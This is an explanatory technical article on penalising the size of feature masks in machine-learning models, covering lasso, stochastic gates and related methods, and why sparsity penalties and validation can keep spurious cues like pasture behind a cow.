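# Penalising the size of feature masks to make models ignore irrelevant features, and the risk of spurious cues

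## Features, masks and spurious cues

A feature mask is a list of numbers, one for each feature of a machine-learning model, that multiplies the features before the model uses them. A 0 removes a feature and a 1 keeps it. "Feature" here means anything a prediction can depend on: an input variable, such as a patient's age or a single pixel, or an internal quantity that the model computes from its inputs, such as the amount of green in a picture. Engineers can add a size penalty to training, which grows with the number of features the mask keeps, to push the model to predict from few of them. They hope that the model will then ignore irrelevant features. However, a feature that is very useful for prediction in the training data can be useless on the data the model sees later.

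Training starts with examples that have known answers, called labels. For instance, each photograph in a set might be labelled "cow" or "camel". A loss function turns the model's errors on these examples into a single number, and an algorithm adjusts the model step by step to reduce that number. The labels are the model's only instruction, and they don't specify which features distinguish a cow from a camel. If two rules give the same answers on every training example, they have the same loss, and which one the model learns depends only on the design of the model and the training algorithm.

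With a mask and a size penalty, the quantity to lower becomes

training loss + λ × (number of features kept).

The factor λ is the penalty strength. It sets how much training loss the model will accept to drop one more feature. A global mask is the same for every input, while a per-input mask is computed anew for each photograph or text. (Counting features is awkward for the usual training algorithms, which need quantities that change smoothly, so there are several ways of doing it.)

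### The cow on the beach

After training, a model is deployed on data that nobody has labelled. Any difference between the training data and the deployment data is a distribution shift. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gave the field its standard example. A commercial image-recognition service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

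The main experiment in "Recognition in Terra Incognita" trained a classifier on pictures from ten automatic wildlife camera sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those sites and nine others. The classifier got 19.06% of the animals wrong at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. Lighting and camera angle changed along with the scenery, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap is due to the background alone.

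*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a thought experiment about classifying images of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reduce its training error with what the paper calls "a simple cheat", classifying green images as cows and beige images as camels.

Testing a model on randomly held-out data, the usual check, does not reveal whether it relies on a spurious cue. The test catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but the cows in the held-out photographs stand on pasture too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) showed the problem with pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate them,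 based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A standard network easily sorted new pictures that followed the same pattern, but it did no better than guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned position.

Geirhos and colleagues called such outcomes shortcut learning, in which a trained model relies on a cue that happened to match the label instead of what its makers wanted it to use. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans well at the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly at others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed on the patient, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

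Larger models can still rely on spurious cues. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text, tends to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" when a picture shows railway tracks, whatever object is on them. In the tests of *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), CLIP did worse in one comparison than a model trained in the ordinary way on the biased data, but several large models were competitive at telling dog breeds apart when the backgrounds shifted. The paper attributes this to the many dogs in such models' training data and the weak link between breed and background. Misleading cues can also come from the objects themselves. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) describes models that mix up the internal features of two objects, or of two parts of one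 object, because the two so often appear together.

Models can also rely on spurious cues in data other than images. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values unevenly doesn't affect their behaviour, but it does change many of the features that describe the problem. The model explained 85% of the variation in the target on the original test problems and 23% on the stretched ones, although the right answers were identical. A second model, restricted to features that stretching cannot alter, explained 45% on both. This demonstration is unusually clean because the two tests differed only in information that the algorithms ignore.

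### Four kinds of feature

What a feature contributes in training and what it contributes in deployment are separate matters, and the definitions below keep them apart.

| Kind of feature | In training | In deployment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | helps predict the label | helps in the same way | the camel's hump |
| Irrelevant | adds nothing once the core features are known | adds nothing once the core features are known | a coin toss recorded with each photograph |
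| Redundant | adds nothing to the other features in use | adds nothing to the other features in use | a second measurement of the same hump |
| Spurious | helps predict the label | the relation has changed or vanished | pasture behind the animal |

Formally, a feature X adds nothing to the set C of core features if P(Y | C, X) = P(Y | C), where Y is the label. This means that once C is known, learning X doesn't change the probability of any label. For a redundant feature, the same equation holds with C replaced by the other features in use.

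Whether a feature is redundant therefore depends on which other features the model has. The coin toss is always useless, but the second measurement of the hump becomes valuable if the first is removed. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, built this into their definitions. They call a feature strongly relevant if the best possible classifier loses accuracy when that feature alone is removed, and weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but would improve the classifier when added to some subset of the other features. Two perfect copies of a useful measurement are both only weakly relevant, since removing one does no harm but removing both does. Yu and Liu (2004), in *Efficient Feature Selection via Analysis of Relevance and Redundancy*, argued that, for this reason, finding relevant features is not enough, and added a separate step to remove redundant ones.

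These older definitions refer to a single distribution of data, so pasture can count as strongly relevant in the training photographs, just like the hump. The word "spurious" is meaningful only when there is a second distribution.

Tanaka and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that carries information about the label in training that the core features lack, but carries none in deployment. This is narrower than the definition in the table in two ways. It excludes a cue whose relation to the label reverses in deployment, because a reliably wrong cue is still informative. It also excludes pasture if the core features fully determine the label, since pasture then adds nothing. However, a model that uses only some of those core features could still rely on pasture, and a size penalty tends to produce such models. The wider definition is therefore more useful here, and a feature that fits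 both the "irrelevant" and the "spurious" rows counts as spurious.

Statisticians similarly distinguish between stable and unstable predictors. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) call a predictor stable if its relation to the outcome stays the same across environments, meaning parts of the data collected under different conditions. The best set of predictors for a single environment is the Markov blanket, the smallest set that makes all other variables redundant for predicting the outcome. They proved that the best set for new environments is a subset of the Markov blanket, which they named the stable blanket, so some predictors that are useful in a single environment should be left out.

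### Disputed words

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine-learning researchers seldom use the term that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 44% of the papers, was that it fails to hold on new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it was harmful (28%) or that a human would not use it (18%). A paper could give more than one reason.

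A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not in another. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night and the range of the tide are correlated because the moon's phase governs both. Neither causes the other, so a statistician calls the correlation spurious. But it will still hold next year and is a decent predictor, so it is not spurious by the definition in the table. Bell and Wang also note that no correlation survives every conceivable change, so anyone who defines "spurious" as failing on new data has to say which changes count. For example, pasture is an excellent cue for cows if the camera always stays on a dairy farm.

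The term "shortcut" is used even more loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "spurious correlation" for a pattern in the data and "shortcut" for a model's use of that pattern. The distinction is helpful because a model can ignore a spurious correlation. The paper also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water) from those that arise in collecting the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. It rejects the formal definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye and colleagues, 2024), under which a spurious attribute is "non-predictive" of the label, on the grounds that a cue can match the label perfectly in the data and still be spurious.

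Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat "shortcut" and "spurious" as largely synonymous, but their experiments address a narrower case. They found that nonlinear networks can prefer a shortcut feature that predicts the label less well than the core feature but is easier to extract. That preference is a fault in how networks learn. A size penalty brings a different danger, which would remain even with a flawless training algorithm, because the spurious cue may be the better predictor in the training data.

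### A running example

We can measure this on a small artificial problem. Each example is a cow or a camel, with equal probability, and is described by 104 yes-or-no columns.

- Three columns are core cues, say the hump, the horns and the shape of the muzzle. Each points to the right animal 80% of the time, in training and in deployment. Given the animal, their errors are independent: a misread hump makes a misread muzzle no likelier.
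- One column records the background, pasture or sand. In training it points to the right animal 85% of the time, with errors independent of the others. In deployment it is right 50% of the time, which is to say useless. A variant of the example lowers the training figure to 60%.
- The other hundred columns are noise, fair coin tosses unconnected with the animal or with each other.

The background is spurious even by Tanaka and colleagues' strict definition. The example has no redundant feature, but adding a copy of the hump column would create one.

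Arjovsky and colleagues used a similar design with real images. They gave each handwritten digit a label that matched its group (0–4 or 5–9) 75% of the time. They then coloured the images red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The same kind of network, given the images in grey, scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test. The shift in the running example is less severe, because the background goes blank in deployment instead of reversing its correlation with the label.

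The penalised loss depends only on the training loss and the number of features kept, not on how the model performs in deployment. Dropping a column of pure noise, or a duplicate, saves λ and loses no real information about the label. Dropping either the hump or the pasture does lose information, and in the 85% version the pasture is the best single column in the table. A size penalty can therefore help remove noise and duplicates, but it gives no reason to keep the hump over the pasture.

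Looking harder at the training data may not settle it. *FiLoRA* (2026) contains a comparison of how well core features and spurious features separate the labels of several data sets. On one measure the two differed only marginally, and in several cases the spurious features did as well or better. (A second measure did rank the core features higher throughout, so the result depends somewhat on the yardstick.)

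Kohavi and John described the extreme case in 1997. FOCUS, an early algorithm, searched for the smallest set of features that determines the label of every training example. Suppose the examples are hospital records that include each patient's social security number. No two patients share a number, so the number alone determines every diagnosis, and FOCUS selects it and discards the symptoms. Kohavi and John expected any classifier trained only on that number to generalise "very poorly".

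## How a penalty on mask size is written and trained

Let x be the features of an example, y its label, m the mask, and f a model with adjustable numbers w, called weights. The penalised loss, which training lowers by adjusting both m and w, is then

average of loss(f(m ⊙ x; w), y) + λ × size(m).

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the model receives m₁x₁, m₂x₂ and so on. The L0 size of a mask is the number of nonzero entries, and the L1 size is the sum of their absolute values. The two sizes are equal when every entry is 0 or 1, but they differ when some entries lie in between.

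### What an L0 penalty keeps

Let L(S) be the lowest training loss that the model can reach with only the features in a set S. Under an L0 penalty, the total cost of S is L(S) + λ|S|, where |S| is the number of features in it. Now take the set with the lowest total cost and remove one feature j. The penalty falls by λ. If the training loss rose by less than λ, the smaller set would be cheaper, and S would not have been the best set after all. So every feature in the best set satisfies

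L(S without j) − L(S) ≥ λ.

By the same reasoning, adding any single feature from outside the best set would lower the loss by at most λ.

How much a feature lowers the loss depends on which other features the model uses. In the running example, a model with no information about the animal has a loss of 1 bit. With unlimited training data, the hump column alone lowers the loss by 0.28 bits. If the model already uses the horns and the muzzle, adding the hump column lowers the loss by only 0.13 bits.

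Checking features one at a time isn't enough to find the best set. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) includes a test problem in which the label is 1 exactly when two coin tosses differ. A search that starts with no features and adds one at a time would stop immediately, because neither toss alone lowers the loss, even though the two together lower it by a full bit.

A search that is guaranteed to succeed must therefore compare whole sets, and d features have 2^d subsets. The 104 columns of the running example have about 2 × 10³¹. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for linear regression, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of features grows. Statisticians long put the practical limit at 30-odd features.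 *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) raised that limit with mixed-integer optimisation, which can rule out large groups of subsets without trying each one. According to Hastie and colleagues, this makes problems with hundreds or thousands of features solvable, although *COMBSS* (2022) describes the approach as still slow in practice. These results are for linear regression, where fitting the model to one subset is almost instant, whereas trying one subset with a neural network means training the network.

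Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which computes how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This method can't minimise the L0 size directly, because changing a mask entry from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count of nonzero entries unchanged. The count falls only when an entry reaches exactly 0.

### The lasso and LassoNet

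The oldest popular solution replaces the count with the L1 size. A linear model predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, and setting the weight βⱼ to 0 removes feature j, so the weights can do the job of a mask. The lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced, minimises

sum of (y − prediction)² + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + …).

The L1 penalty falls at a constant rate as a weight shrinks, so a weight that improves the fit at a lower rate goes all the way to 0. A squared penalty flattens out near 0, so it usually leaves many small weights in place.

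A drawback of the lasso is that it also shrinks the weights it keeps. Suppose three features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, and ordinary least squares gives them weights of 3, 1 and 0.4. An L0 penalty with a cut-off at 0.5 leaves 3, 1 and 0. The lasso with the same cut-off subtracts 0.5 from each weight, stopping at 0, and leaves 2.5, 0.5 and 0. This is called soft thresholding.

Shrinkage can improve or worsen predictions. In the simulations by Hastie and colleagues, the lasso generally predicted better when the data were noisy, and best subset selection did better when the signal was strong. A compromise that partly undoes the lasso's shrinkage did best overall. On Tibshirani's prostate cancer data, the lasso and best subset selection chose the same three of eight predictors.

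Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, extended the lasso to neural networks. Their model adds a linear part to a network g:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + g(x).

The L1 penalty applies only to the linear weights θ. The network's first-layer weights must satisfy |Wⱼₖ| ≤ M|θⱼ|, where Wⱼₖ is the weight from feature j to unit k. When θⱼ reaches 0, every first-layer weight for feature j must also be 0, so the feature no longer affects the model's output. Setting M to 0 gives the ordinary lasso, while a very large M gives an unrestricted network.

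Gradient descent tends to leave L1-penalised weights small but not zero, as *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* notes. LassoNet therefore follows each gradient step with a form of soft thresholding that adjusts θⱼ and feature j's first-layer weights together. Training starts with all the features and gradually raises λ until none are left, producing a series of models that use progressively fewer features. Lemhadri and colleagues tested this on Boston house prices, adding 13 columns of random noise to the 13 real features. The model with the lowest test error used 13 features, 12 of them real. This is good evidence that the method removes irrelevant features, but the test included no feature whose relation to the price changed.

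### Gates that open at random

Another way to make the count smooth is to make the mask random. Suppose that gate j is 1 with probability πⱼ and 0 otherwise. The expected number of open gates is π₁ + π₂ + …, which changes smoothly as the probabilities change. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, used this sum as the penalty and minimised

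expected training loss + λ × (π₁ + π₂ + …).

The first term is still awkward, because a gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no slope. Louizos and colleagues replaced it with what they call a hard concrete gate, computed in two steps from a random number u between 0 and 1:

s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + ln α) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second step stretches that range slightly at both ends, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the gate z has a nonzero chance of being exactly 0 or 1. Training adjusts α, which sets how often the gate opens, while β controls how strongly the values gather at the two ends. With these settings, the probability that the gate is not 0 is sigmoid(ln α + 2.4β), and the penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities. Unlike the lasso, this penalty doesn't shrink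 the weights of features that stay.

Louizos and colleagues wanted smaller, faster networks, and put their gates on groups of weights. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* put gates on the inputs and used a simpler formula:

z = min(1, max(0, μ + ε)),

where ε is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Training adjusts μ, and the gate is open with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After training, the noise is switched off. During training it has a useful side effect. A feature whose gate has closed still gets through now and then, so the gate can reopen if the feature turns out to help. Without noise, a feature eliminated early stayed out for good.

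The paper compared the two kinds of gate on handwritten 3s and 8s, with λ set to keep about six pixels, and repeated the training from 20 random starting points. The hard concrete gates selected quite different pixels from run to run, and the variance in the number selected was 3.8, compared with 1 for the simpler gates. Average test accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% and 92.4%. Very different small sets of pixels can therefore predict about equally well, and when they do, the loss gives little basis for choosing between them.

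The simpler gates remain in use. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for predicting survival times, applies the same random mask to every patient in a training batch, so that it learns which features matter across the population.

### Masks of zeros and ones

Jia and Rinard (2023), in *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask*, removed the randomness. Each mask entry has a hidden number r, and the entry is 1 if r is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. To train r, the algorithm computes how the loss would change with the mask entry and uses that to update r, as if the rounding step weren't there. This method, called the straight-through estimator, lacks a rigorous justification but often works well. It lets a removed feature return, because r keeps changing while the entry is 0.

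Jia and Rinard argue that gates with values between 0 and 1 make a model perform worse, because it trains with partly open gates but is then used with each feature fully included or excluded. They also report that the probabilities in the stochastic-gate method did not converge in their experiments. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* reported that its gates converged to 0 or 1 on all its synthetic data sets, but it recommended stopping early and applying a cut-off when the signal was weak. The disagreement may therefore be due to how strong the signal is in each data set.

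### Fixing the number of features

An engineer who wants exactly 20 features can build that number into the method and do without λ. Iterative hard thresholding, which *On Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods for High-dimensional M-Estimation* (2014) sets out for general loss functions, repeats two steps:

1. Move all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. Keep the k weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to 0.

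*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes the second step as a projection, which replaces the weights with the nearest list that has at most k non-zero entries. The method is fast, but it can end up with the wrong set of features. *Between hard and soft thresholding* (2018) explains that, without strong assumptions, the algorithm is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the best solution with some smaller number of features. Researchers are still refining the first step. For example, *Scaled-Gradient Hard Thresholding Algorithms for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2026) damps all but the largest components of each move.

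Dong and Arık (2023), in *SLM*, fix the size of a neural network's mask with a function called sparsemax, which turns any list of scores into the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Low scores often become exactly 0. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 become about 0.53, 0.43 and 0.03, but doubling the scores first gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A larger multiplier leaves fewer non-zero entries, and Dong and Arık derived a formula for the multiplier that leaves the desired number. Training begins with many features and cuts down to the target in five steps over the first half of the run, so that it doesn't lock in a random early selection.

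Dong and Arık suggest that using fewer features helps a model generalise, partly by reducing its reliance on spurious patterns, but nothing in their training objective favours that outcome. Besides the usual loss, SLM has a term that rewards selecting features that carry more information about the training labels. In the 85% version of the running example, the background column carries 0.39 bits and the hump carries 0.28, so this term favours the background.

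### The rescaling loophole

An L1 penalty on a separate mask doesn't work on its own, though it looks like the natural way to extend the lasso to networks. If the first layer of a network multiplies each masked feature mⱼxⱼ by a weight Wⱼₖ, then halving every mask entry and doubling every first-layer weight leaves each product Wⱼₖmⱼ unchanged. The predictions and training loss stay the same, but the L1 penalty halves. After ten rounds of this, the penalty is less than a thousandth of its original size, and the mask still keeps every feature.

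Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, described the general problem that an L1 penalty on only one layer can be made as small as we like by dividing that layer's weights by a large number and multiplying the next layer's by the same number. They add that gradient descent does this only slowly. An L1-penalised mask may therefore seem to work in practice, but the size of its entries can reflect the learning rate and the length of training as well as the usefulness of the features.

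Counting the non-zero entries closes the loophole, because halving an entry doesn't change the count. BinMask doesn't allow an entry of one half anyway. Random gates allow in-between values, but their noise stops the next layer from compensating for a smaller μ. For example, a gate with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 is open 84% of the time. Halving μ lowers the penalty, but the gate is then open only 69% of the time, and doubling the next layer's weights can't restore the feature when the gate is closed.

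A penalty on the weights also works in simple cases. If a feature passes through one mask entry m and one weight v, and the total penalty is |m| + v², then the penalty is 2 when m and v are both 1. Halving m and doubling v raises it to 4.5. More generally, if the penalty is λ|m| + κv² and training finds the m and v that minimise it for a given product p = mv, the minimum is proportional to |p|^(2/3). The penalty then acts on the product, which determines the prediction, and is steeper near 0 than the lasso penalty.

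This remedy fails if the first layer is followed by batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit's output to a standard spread. Ye and colleagues point out that scaling all the weights before such a step does not change its output. Halving every mask entry doesn't change it either, so the mask can shrink without the weights growing, and a penalty on the weights does not prevent this. Sparsemax avoids the problem because the mask entries it produces always add up to 1. So does the softmax function, which *Feature Selection Using Batch-Wise Attenuation and Feature Mask Normalization* (Liao, Latty and Yang, 2020) uses to compute its mask. But softmax never gives an exact 0, so their method ranks the features and the user keeps the top few.

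One could also fix the weights before training the mask. Breiman's non-negative garotte, which Tibshirani credits as the inspiration for the lasso, multiplies each ordinary least-squares weight by a non-negative factor and limits the sum of the factors. This is in effect an L1-limited mask on a frozen model, so the weights can't grow to compensate for smaller factors. However, a poor initial fit leads to a poor mask.

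LassoNet is a borderline case because its constraint forces the first-layer weights down along with θ but doesn't limit the later layers. In principle, a network could shrink θ and its first layer together, then enlarge its second layer to compensate and to replace the linear part's contribution. The good results on noise columns suggest that training doesn't usually reach this solution.

### Inputs, internal features and weights

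Engineers use the same penalties on inputs, internal features and individual weights, but only a mask on inputs can guarantee that a model ignores an input. If a global mask has a 0 for feature j, the model receives a 0 in place of that feature on every example, so its output cannot change when the feature does. A per-input mask gives no such guarantee, because the mask may be calculated using the feature. Even with a global mask, the model can still use the information in a removed feature if another feature contains it, as when the mask removes the hump column but keeps a copy.

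An input mask is often unsuitable for photographs. Each input is a pixel, so a global mask removes fixed positions in the frame, but cows and pasture can appear anywhere in it. To ignore pasture, a model needs a mask on internal features, such as the amount of green a network has computed. Masking one of these features doesn't remove pasture if another responds to a related cue, such as the texture of grass. Somebody also has to find out what each internal feature represents.

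A mask on individual weights can make a network very sparse without making it ignore any inputs. Suppose the 104 columns of the running example feed into 50 units, which takes 5,200 weights. Removing 98% of the weights leaves 104. If these include one for each column, the network still uses every coin toss. To drop an input, the mask has to remove all 50 of its weights. Jia and Rinard note that masking an input is equivalent to masking its whole group of first-layer weights. A network keeping its accuracy after losing most of its weights is therefore not evidence that it uses few features.

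### Choosing the penalty strength

Setting λ too low leaves noise in the model, and setting it too high removes core features. Some classical rules fix λ in advance. Louizos and colleagues point out that AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for choosing between statistical models, are L0 penalties with particular values of λ. For a model with one weight per feature and 200 training examples, these values are about 0.007 and 0.019 bits. They are meant to offset the small improvement that even a useless feature brings by chance. In the 85% version of the running example, adding the background to the three core cues lowers the training loss by 0.14 bits, far more than either penalty, so both criteria would keep the background.

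There is less theory for neural networks. *A phase transition for finding needles in nonlinear haystacks* offers a simple rule for setting a lasso-type penalty in a network, but *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023), which lets the gates depend on the context, lists tuning the penalty as a limitation of its method. The effect of λ can also be abrupt. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier with hard concrete gates on groups of weights. More than 80% of the network remained over several orders of magnitude of λ, and then the share suddenly dropped below 40%.

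They proposed setting a target size and letting λ adjust itself during training:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step × (current size − target size)).

A method with a target size raises the penalty while the mask is too large and lowers it once the mask is small enough. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which half of a network's weights had to be removed. Finding a suitable fixed penalty coefficient λ took seven training runs, while a method with a target can reach the required size in one.

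Some mask sizes cannot be selected by any fixed λ. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 0.50 with one feature, 0.45 with two and 0.20 with three. Two features beat one only if λ is below 0.05, and they beat three only if λ is above 0.25, so no λ selects two. Setting a target size avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose the target. Ramirez and colleagues recommend targets for firm requirements, such as a memory limit, and accept that a penalty may suit a softer preference. The number of features a model should use is closer to a soft preference, because it is seldom known in advance.

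Most researchers choose λ or the target size by validation. They set aside some of the labelled data, train a model on the rest for each candidate value, and keep the value whose model does best on the held-out data. Tibshirani used fivefold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and holds out each in turn. With 15 candidate values, that took 75 fits. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* trained on 450 synthetic examples and used another 50 for validation, and Liao and colleagues used 10% of the training samples to tune the methods they compared.

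This kind of validation is good at exposing noise. Of the hundred coin-toss columns, the best might match the animal in 59% of 200 training examples by chance, but it will match in only about half of the held-out examples. Validation does not expose a spurious cue such as pasture, because the cue also predicts the animal in the held-out photographs.

In the running example, a model that makes the best use of the three core columns alone is right 89.6% of the time, in both training and deployment. If the model can also use the background in its 85% version, the best rule for the training data is to follow the core cues when all three agree and the background when they don't. A model that follows this rule is right 92.0% of the time on validation data but 75.2% of the time in deployment. Choosing by validation accuracy therefore selects the model that does worse in deployment, and a larger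 validation set would only make that choice more certain. The held-out data must come from conditions in which the background no longer matches the animal to reveal the problem.

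## What removing irrelevant features gains

A column of coin tosses is unrelated to the animal, but a model trained on few examples may use it anyway. In 20 photographs from the running example, a given coin-toss column has about a 2% chance of matching the animal at least 15 times. With a hundred such columns, the chance that at least one does so is 88%. That column looks almost as good as the hump, which is right 80% of the time, but it is right only half the time on new photographs.

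Such accidents quickly become rarer with more photographs. The probability that a coin-toss column matches at least 75% of m examples is at most e^(−m/8), so with d noise columns the probability that at least one does is at most d × e^(−m/8). Keeping this bound below 1% takes 74 examples for a hundred columns, 111 for ten thousand and 148 for a million. Each hundredfold increase in the number of noise columns adds only about 37 examples, because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of columns.

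That calculation looks at one column at a time, but a model that combines columns has many more ways to match the labels by chance. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, trained a small network with two hidden layers of 16 units on 1,000 examples whose features were all random. With 64 features, the network had 1,329 parameters and could memorise the labels, even though the features carried no information about them.

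### Why some methods need far more data

Some methods that combine columns still need only logarithmically more data as the number of features grows. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved this for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, with an L1 penalty on its weights. If some logistic regression model predicts well from only r features, the penalised model will, with high probability, come within any chosen margin of that model's loss once it has enough examples. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the total number of features, though it can grow faster with r. The proof covers the usual practice of choosing the penalty strength on held-out data.

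Replacing the L1 penalty with a squared (L2) penalty loses this advantage. Each example can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per feature, so rotating all the training and test points together mixes the features. A method is rotation-invariant if its predictions stay the same after any such rotation. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which leaves the sum of squares at 1 but raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to about 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours a rule that uses one feature over an equally accurate rule that uses a mixture, while the squared penalty does not change with rotation.

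A rotation-invariant method has to search all directions, not just the feature axes. Ng proved that for every such method there is a problem that takes a number of examples at least proportional to the total number of features, even though the label depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold. The result applies to support vector machines with the usual kernels and to ordinary neural networks, provided their random starting weights have no preferred direction. It doesn't apply to decision trees that split on one feature at a time.

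The theorem describes a worst case, but the gap also appeared in Ng's simulations. With 100 examples, one relevant feature and up to 1,000 features in total, the L1 model's error stayed very low, while the L2 model's error quickly approached 50%, no better than guessing. The L1 model also did better when three features were relevant, and when every feature carried some information but the amount fell exponentially from one feature to the next.

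An input mask breaks rotation invariance because each of its entries applies to one input column. This removes an obstacle, but it doesn't extend Ng's guarantee to masked networks. The guarantee relies on training that finds the best penalised weights, which is easy for logistic regression, whereas training a masked network can get stuck on a poor mask.

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, proved that the gap remains even when there are more examples than features. In their setting, s of the d features determine the probability of each label, and the n training labels are drawn at random from those probabilities. For any rotation-invariant method, the excess risk (the extra loss on new data compared with the best possible predictor) is at least proportional to (d − 1)/n, even if training stops early. The paper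 also gives a simple method whose excess risk is of order s log d / n. With s and n fixed, going from 50 features to 5,000 multiplies the first rate by 102 and the second by 2.2.

The simple method writes each weight as a product, wⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, and runs gradient descent on both factors. A weight then changes at a rate proportional to its current size. All the weights start small, those of the relevant features take off first, and training stops before the noise weights catch up. This product has the same form as a mask entry multiplied by a first-layer weight. A separate mask can therefore favour small sets of features even without a penalty, as long as training stops at the right time. (The paper's bound on the error in the weights also contains a term that does not shrink as n grows, so the s log d / n rate describes it only while that term is small.)

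This result depends on the labels being random. If each training example came with its exact probability, say "70% cow", rotation-invariant methods could recover the right weights as soon as n exceeded d. Ordinary data sets record only "cow" or "camel", so a model can use the noise columns to fit the randomness in the labels.

### When many features are better

Ng and Ghosh et al. consider labels that depend on a few columns. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden et al., 2022) examines the opposite case, a target that varies smoothly in every direction, with no column mattering more than the others.

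One study compared two ways of training a network with one hidden layer. In feature learning, the hidden units adapt to the data, and a slight L1 penalty or very small starting weights leave the network with a limited number of distinct units. In lazy training, the hidden units of a very wide network barely change, and the prediction combines a great many of them. The test error falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples. For a very smooth target with five inputs, the study's formulas give β = 1.75 for feature learning and 2.5 for the standard form of lazy training. Ten times as much data therefore divides the error by about 56 with feature learning and 316 with lazy training.

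The difference comes from the shape of the units. Each one is flat on one side of a boundary and slopes on the other, so a sum of relatively few units has creases where the target has none. Lazy training also gave lower test error in fully connected networks, where every unit receives every pixel, on three standard image datasets. Its predictions changed less when a slight warp moved each pixel by one position on average. Slightly stretching a picture of a cow doesn't change its correct label, and a small number of units represents this kind of smoothness badly.

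"Sparse" here refers to hidden units, so the result is more of a warning about masks on internal features, not evidence against masking inputs. If the label depends smoothly on many internal features, a small mask can make predictions worse even when the data contain no spurious cue. Petrini and colleagues agree that feature learning helps when the label doesn't depend on some inputs, such as the pixels at the corner of an image. They also note that it improves modern image networks, which are designed differently from fully connected ones. Lazy training is rotation-invariant, which hurts it when only a few columns matter but not when no direction is special.

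### How much planted noise the methods remove

Passemiers and colleagues tested whether neural selection methods remove noise in practice by hiding a few relevant features among random decoys, with up to 2,048 features in total and 1,000 examples. In the "ring" data, the label depends on whether two features place a point inside a ring. In the "XOR" data, it depends on whether exactly one of two features exceeds one half. Two further data sets combine these rules, and the second also has a rule based on the sum of two more features. Each method ranked all the features, and its score was the percentage of the p relevant features that appeared in its top p, averaged over all the sizes tested.

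| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring and XOR | Ring, XOR and sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
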